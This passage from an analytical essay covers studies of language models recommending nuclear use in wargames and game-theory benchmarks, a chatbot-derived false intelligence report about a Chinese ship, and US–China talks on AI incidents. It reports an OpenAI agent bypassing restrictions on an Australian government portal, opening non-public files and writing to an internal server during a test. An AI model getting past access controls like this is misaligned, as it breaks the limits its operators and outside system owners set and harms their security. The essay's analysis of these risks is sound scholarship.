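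The advice varied widely with the country asking for it. The models recommended nuclear options to North Korea 31 percent of the time and to the United States 10 percent of the time. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states rely on early nuclear threats. Pakistan, for example, uses them to deter a conventional attack.

Alarming language had a smaller effect. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

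A model's behaviour in a crisis also poorly predicted its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini declined about 70 percent of the time.

The list of answers the models had to choose from may have made them look less cooperative than they were. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of questions with the option to reject every answer, the models rejected them all in 14 of 24 arms control cases, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A bargaining theorist would recognise this as an attempt to make a deal that neither side could safely cheat on. Payne's ladder did not include this option.

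### Removing the fear of retaliation

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) separated the nuclear taboo from fear of retaliation by giving only one side nuclear weapons. A model advised a country called Alpha on the last round of a contest with Beta, which could not retaliate. A nuclear launch would destroy Beta and guarantee victory. Depending on the scenario, Alpha was losing badly, tied or winning by a wide margin.

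The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent gave it to nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times. The table shows some of the launch rates.

| Model | Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tied | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Winning | 40% | 0% |
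| Claude Opus 4.6 | Losing | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Winning | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | Winning | 100% | 97% |

Deterrence cannot explain why some models held back, since launching carried no risk. Claude Sonnet often wrote about the moral consequences or the lives at stake, particularly in Japanese and French. In the English runs where Alpha was already winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 where it used such language and 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent cautions that this does not prove the words caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

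Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, so a model that reasons in Japanese draws on different associations. To test whether the language of reasoning mattered, the study specified which language Claude Sonnet should think in when Alpha was winning. With an English prompt, it launched 93 percent of the time when thinking in English and 37 percent when thinking in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched 80 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from 93. Another Claude model had translated the prompts, but translation can't explain the gap between the first two figures because they come from the same English text.

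However, telling the model to do all its thinking in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, so a seemingly harmless instruction mattered about as much as the change of language. Other languages also did not always make models more cautious. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched 53 percent of the time in English and 100 percent in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

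The experiment shows that a model's refusal to discuss nuclear war in one setting does not guarantee restraint in another. Touchent presented the task as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The game also described victory as the only goal and attached no penalty to the launch. Given these conditions, the high rates do not show that the models would recommend destroying a real country.

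### Cooperation in standard games

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt test strategic reasoning more cleanly because their payoffs are explicit. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short dilemmas based on six simple games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

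Across 15 models, 39 percent of choices did not produce the best combined result for the two sides. The table shows some models' success rates in the three games that matter most for theories of war.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

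Calling every other choice a failure is fair for judging the collective result, but it makes less sense for testing advice to one government. Grok usually defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the textbook answer for a selfish player, though cooperation makes more sense in a Stag Hunt.

Claude and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt, the reverse of what this logic implies. They may have been responding to the moral tone of the stories rather than the payoffs. If so, a government that consulted them about an AI race might get advice that depended more on how its staff described the race than on which game it was actually playing.

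Cobben and colleagues found that changing the game with measures borrowed from game theory improved results by up to 31 percent, and that mediation worked best. This suggests that institutions that help states cooperate might also help AI systems negotiating on those states' behalf.

### What the results imply for AI advisers

Three of these experiments on nuclear decisions or games included GPT-5.2 under quite different conditions, as did Payne's.

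| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, without a deadline | Lead a state through a long crisis | Crossed the nuclear threshold in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state that had to win by a fixed turn | Crossed it in 8 of 8 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Win against a rival that could not retaliate | Launched in 100% of runs |

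How aggressively GPT-5.2 behaved depended on whether it had to win, whether the game was about to end and whether the rival could retaliate, so it makes little sense to describe its aggression in general terms. In a real crisis, officials would put several of these pressures into a prompt without intending to. For example, officials who need an answer before a deadline would naturally mention the deadline.

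AI Frontiers argues that this research distracts from more likely dangers, because no leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use.

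That is a strong argument against treating Payne's game as a forecast of machines launching missiles. It is less convincing when applied to AI advice, because an AI system can affect a decision by shaping the assessments and options that officials pass to their superiors. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some of those officials will accept its suggestions too readily.

Inconsistent answers create another risk. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, an official who asks it five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. Someone who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then present the answer as independent support. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, changing the order of the options and varying the country. They also advise testing the complete system officials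 would use, because added documents and instructions can change the underlying model's behaviour.

### What they leave out about states

None of the three nuclear experiments of 2026 had human players. A newspaper headline said that AI models were more willing than people to start a nuclear war, and AI Frontiers describes it as accurate, but Payne's tournament could not show this. People have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but nobody has asked them to play this game, with its scoring and deadlines. Human players might also use nuclear weapons more freely when destroying a city has no real consequences for them.

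Unlike a real president, a model playing one has no generals who might object, no allies who might refuse to help and no family in the capital. It is a single decision-maker with a fixed goal, so it is closer than any government to the unitary state of bargaining theory. Its behaviour can therefore show whether a theory's reasoning is easy to follow, but it is much weaker evidence of whether governments follow that reasoning.

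More realistic scenarios produce less dramatic results. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, Leo Keay describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035 involving the United States, China and Russia. Keay gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and ran the simulations hundreds of times. States tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war in one region, and that use usually remained limited. Most conflicts ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining rather than a clear victory.

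Keay reached similar conclusions in exercises with human players and treats the agreement as support for the simulations. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the model had not been given lessons from wargames. Keay aims to find paths to escalation that planners have overlooked, and does not claim to predict what governments will do. A simulation can be useful for finding such paths even if it gets the probabilities wrong.

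Testing the bargaining theory itself would require a different game, in which both sides lose something they value by fighting and can propose a settlement and later break it. Human teams and language models could then play the same crisis, while the researcher varied only how much each side knew or how quickly power was shifting. Quek's laboratory experiment did this with people and small sums of money, and running it with language models would cost very little.

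## Incidents and US–China diplomacy in 2026

The wargames and simulations left out some ordinary failures, such as an analyst sending out an unchecked report or a company taking weeks to notice what its software has done. Two incidents that became public in September 2026 involved failures of this kind, and they are an early test of a theory of inadvertent escalation that the political scientist James Johnson published in 2022.

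### How AI could escalate a conflict by mistake

Johnson started from an argument Barry Posen made about the Cold War. Suppose one side bombs its enemy's radars so that its own aircraft can fly safely. If the enemy also relies on those radars to warn of a nuclear attack, it may conclude that the attacker is trying to disarm it, and prepare to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Neither side planned a nuclear war, and the attacker may not realize that it has made one more likely.

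Johnson argues that AI could make such mistakes more likely. It speeds up operations, which leaves leaders less time to discover that a warning is false. It is also opaque, so an officer may be unable to check how a system reached its conclusion. And it could worsen the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces, which often share satellites and communications networks, and sometimes missiles. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either kind of warhead. An AI system that finds mobile launchers for a conventional strike may also find nuclear ones, and their owner cannot be sure that the attacker will spare them.

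The classic false alarm came in 1983, long before modern AI, when the Soviet early-warning system indicated an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real first strike. Erin Dumbacher retells the case in a Foreign Affairs analysis, which Dnes.bg summarises in *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*

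Suppose that the chance of an attack on an ordinary night was 1 in 100,000, that the system would detect 99 percent of attacks, and that it gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack would still be only about 1 percent. If a severe crisis had raised the chance of an attack that night to 1 in 100, it would be 91 percent after the same alarm. Petrov's extra clue, the small size of the apparent attack, could then have been decisive. If a real attack would look that small only 1 percent of the time, and a false alarm would do so half the time, the chance of an attack would fall from 91 to 17 percent.

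Dumbacher notes that American policy requires humans to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but she wants humans to keep control of early warning as well. AI systems can invent facts, and a convincing fake video could fool a president during the few minutes available for a decision.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

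According to CNN's account, as retold in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

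Commanders believed the report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed teams were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely. They found that its contents came from AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The ship continued its voyage.

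A second human reading late in the process stopped the boarding, after the analyst and the commanders who first acted on the report had missed the error. If the second reading was routine, it would probably catch the next mistake too. But CNN's sources said the military has no common standards for catching AI errors, which suggests that luck played a part.

The formatting may have done as much harm as the false conclusion, because it made a chatbot's output look like ordinary intelligence. Suppose commanders value stopping a real shipment at 100 and would lose 60 by boarding an innocent Chinese ship. They should then board if the report is more than 37.5 percent likely to be right. Suppose also that ordinary reports are right 90 percent of the time and unchecked chatbot conclusions 30 percent. If one report in five is an unchecked chatbot conclusion and nobody can tell which, a report has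 a 78 percent chance of being right, so they board. If they knew the report was an unchecked chatbot conclusion, they would not board, because 30 percent is below the threshold.

This is a simpler kind of opacity than the one Johnson describes. The commanders only needed to know that the analyst had used a neural network, not how it worked. Their trust also differs from the over-reliance on automated advice found in experiments, where people knew the advice came from a machine.

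Speed mattered mainly in intelligence analysis. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of the CNN story, reports that some veteran officials blamed AI for pressure to produce intelligence faster. Several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools. Entanglement played no part because the only nuclear equipment in the case did not exist.

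One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is probably an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, and inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. AI played no part in that mistake. The dispute angered Beijing but caused no fighting. Still, a forcible boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, particularly if the crew had resisted.

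Later accounts added mistakes. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper citing an analysis in the National Interest, dates the incident to 26 September, eight days after CNN published the story. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, mentioned the incident in an editorial written before the Washington summit of 24 September, but attributed it to an automated surveillance platform instead of an analyst with a chatbot.

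All of these accounts rely on CNN's story, so they don't independently confirm it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes CNN's story to four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not commented. The broad outline seems credible, but outsiders cannot check how close the troops came to boarding.

### An intrusion that no government ordered

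The second incident is much better established. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June. Reuters' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI has acknowledged the intrusion.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian health statistics portal, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI was testing the agent by having it research public spending on medicine, and the portal had blocked its access to some information. OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The government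 does not believe that the agent reached any personal data, but three other Australian agencies may also be affected.

Australia treated this as misconduct by a company. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the government threatened legal consequences. But Australia is an American ally, and the files came from a statistics service. A rival that found the same agent in its power grid might react less calmly.

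Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), writes that the case raised for the first time the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. That overstates how new the problem is, since Moscow had not authorised the downing of the American spy plane over Cuba in 1962. But in 1962 an officer chose to fire and his superiors could ask him why, whereas in this case it seems that nobody chose to break in.

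Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's agent enters the control system of a Chinese power station during a crisis, and Beijing thinks there is an even chance that Washington ordered it. A denial should not change that estimate, since a guilty government would issue one too.

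Records of the agent's instructions and actions would be better evidence. Suppose an innocent government could produce convincing records within a day 80 percent of the time, and a guilty one could forge them 10 percent of the time. Beijing should then lower its estimate of guilt to 11 percent if the records arrive and raise it to 82 percent if they don't.

OpenAI could not have provided such records in time. The company took 54 days to notice the Australian intrusion and another 30 to report it. Reuters also reports that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, went unnoticed for about a week. During such a delay, an innocent government would have nothing to show a suspicious rival and might not even know there was anything to explain.

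Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's actions only if it directed or controlled them, but it must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other states. A government that learns about a runaway agent and leaves it running is therefore in a much worse legal position than one that never knew. How a government responds to the discovery may be better evidence of its intentions than the intrusion itself.

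The victim also has to avoid making "the agent did it" too useful an excuse. Suppose a deliberate intrusion is worth 20 to the attacker. If governments can always avoid punishment by blaming an agent, they will attack through agents. But if the victim demands compensation of 30 whatever the cause, a deliberate attacker loses 10. An innocent government would have to pay too, but it could recover the money from the company, which would then have more reason to control its agents.

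Compensation is a reasonable response to stolen files, but it would not help if an intruder seemed to be disabling a nuclear warning system, because leaders might have only minutes to decide what the intrusion meant. Entanglement would matter most in such a case, and neither incident was nearly similar enough to test its effects.

### Near-misses that stay secret

Anonymous officials made the error about the ship public. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion, but Reuters reports that the company chose not to disclose some of its agents' malicious activity. Reuters also reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed cases of agents getting into outside systems.

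A single published near-miss is compatible with quite different levels of danger. Suppose that one in ten of the dangerous false reports officials catch in time reaches the press. One published near-miss would then suggest about ten catches. If officials catch 90 percent of such reports, it would also suggest about one that nobody caught, and if they catch only half, about ten.

The absence of a war is weak reassurance for the same reason. If ten near-misses like the one involving the ship had all ended without fighting, the chance of any one leading to fighting could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

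Publicity can also make AI look worse than it is. Reporters rarely hear about the cargoes that AI identified correctly, and analysts made serious mistakes without it, as in the *Yinhe* case. Researchers would need records of both successes and failures to tell whether AI has raised or lowered the error rate, and armed forces have good reasons to keep those records secret.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

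Diplomats were already working on the problem when the two cases became public. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) traces the talks to November 2024, when the United States and China agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

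Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their summit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's description of a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry still called it AI.

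On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, outlined plans to discuss how to test advanced models before release, preserve human control and create the channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether the channel was operating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The stronger promise therefore rests on Bessent's interview, and the word "major" leaves each government wide discretion over which operations it covers.

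Lonergan treats these steps as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary actions that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. Lonergan argues that they are not arms control, because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

In terms of bargaining theory, such measures address mistaken beliefs but not the commitment problem. This modest aim suits the two incidents, which involved a false belief about a ship's cargo and an act that a victim could easily have misread.

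### Hotlines and human control

Experts from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing released more detailed proposals before the autumn talks. BOL News, a Pakistani outlet, reports that Brookings' Melanie Sisson wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed similar rules and asked both governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, each could claim to have such control while giving machines very different amounts of freedom.

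Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If a defensive system automatically struck back at suspicious activity, its government could call before the other side retaliated and explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has formally adopted these proposals.

The Cold War precedent for an AI hotline is mixed. Christian Ruhl, quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argues for one by recalling that before 1963 the Soviet ambassador in Washington relied on a telegraph messenger and could only hope that he went straight to the office. After the Cuban missile crisis the two countries set up a direct link, which leaders used during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The link had existed for 20 years by the time of Petrov's false alarm, but it played no part in resolving the incident,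 and Petrov had to make up his mind within minutes.

A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes to remedy this with a standing dialogue like the two countries' talks on military encounters at sea, with regular meetings and a narrow scope. Officials who already know each other may be more likely to answer. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted before the Shenzhen meeting, asked the more basic questions of what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line.

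The table compares the main measures against the problems they would have to solve. It also includes a domestic rule that analysts must label AI-generated intelligence.

| Measure | False report about the ship | Intrusion by a company's agent | Fear of a rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of military action | No help, because people made every decision | No help, because no armed force was involved | No effect |
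| Hotline | Washington could have asked about the cargo, but might not have believed the answer | Helps only once the company has noticed | No effect |
| Labels on AI-generated intelligence | Would probably have led to an earlier check | No effect | No effect |
| Chip restrictions | No effect | No effect | Could increase it in China |

Human control looks weakest in the table, although it has attracted the most agreement. It would still matter for automated launch systems and weapons that return fire by themselves. But in the ship case, people asked the chatbot, sent the report and prepared to board, so a government could have kept its promise of human control and still caused the crisis.

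In the 1993 *Yinhe* case, China's denials did not satisfy Washington, and only a search settled the matter. A hotline call about the cargo might have gone the same way, so a hotline needs some way to exchange evidence quickly. Sharing an agent's records might be easier than opening a laboratory to inspectors, although a company would worry about revealing how its systems work.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular exchanges between technical experts and turning to red lines only after the two sides have built some trust. Tsinghua University's security research centre, CISS, would begin with misuse by non-state groups, particularly cyberattacks and biological weapons. Progress there would benefit both governments without requiring either to reveal much about its own plans.

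### Racing while talking

Neither government has agreed to slow down. At the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that a country in the lead does not open up its work. China's latest five-year plan, as quoted by Lonergan, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

The race models predict this behaviour both in a Prisoner's Dilemma and in a Stag Hunt between players who distrust each other, so the behaviour alone does not show which game the two governments think they are playing.

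The hotline does not settle the question either, because even states determined to race should want one. In the race payoff table, two racing states each get −0.8 when the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If a hotline cut that risk to 12 percent by preventing accidental wars, each would get 0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 20 = 1.12 without slowing down. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, similarly argues that talks require mutual self-interest rather than trust.

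Making the race safer can weaken the case for stopping it, so progress on preventing accidents need not bring joint restraint any closer. At a 12 percent risk, racing alone would be worth 6.4, more than the 6 from joint restraint, and the Stag Hunt would become a Prisoner's Dilemma again. This is a poor reason to reject a hotline, which could not stop a company from losing control of its own system and so would probably reduce the total risk by much less than in the example.

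Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump has more room to approve the talks because he believes the United States has a comfortable lead, though Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump's boast of a lead could also alarm Beijing if Chinese leaders believed it, as Mueller had warned.

After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. If the restrictions work, they widen the American lead and increase the shift in power that could make a preventive attack attractive. If China can catch up by making its own chips or copying American models, the restrictions only delay it.

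So far Beijing has not behaved like a desperate government. It extended the suspension of some tariffs in November, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting between the two leaders despite the dispute over chips. Chinese leaders may expect to catch up, or doubt that AI will bring a decisive advantage. But a government preparing covert sabotage would also have reason to appear relaxed, so three friendly summits in a year are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if they thought the American lead was about to become permanent.
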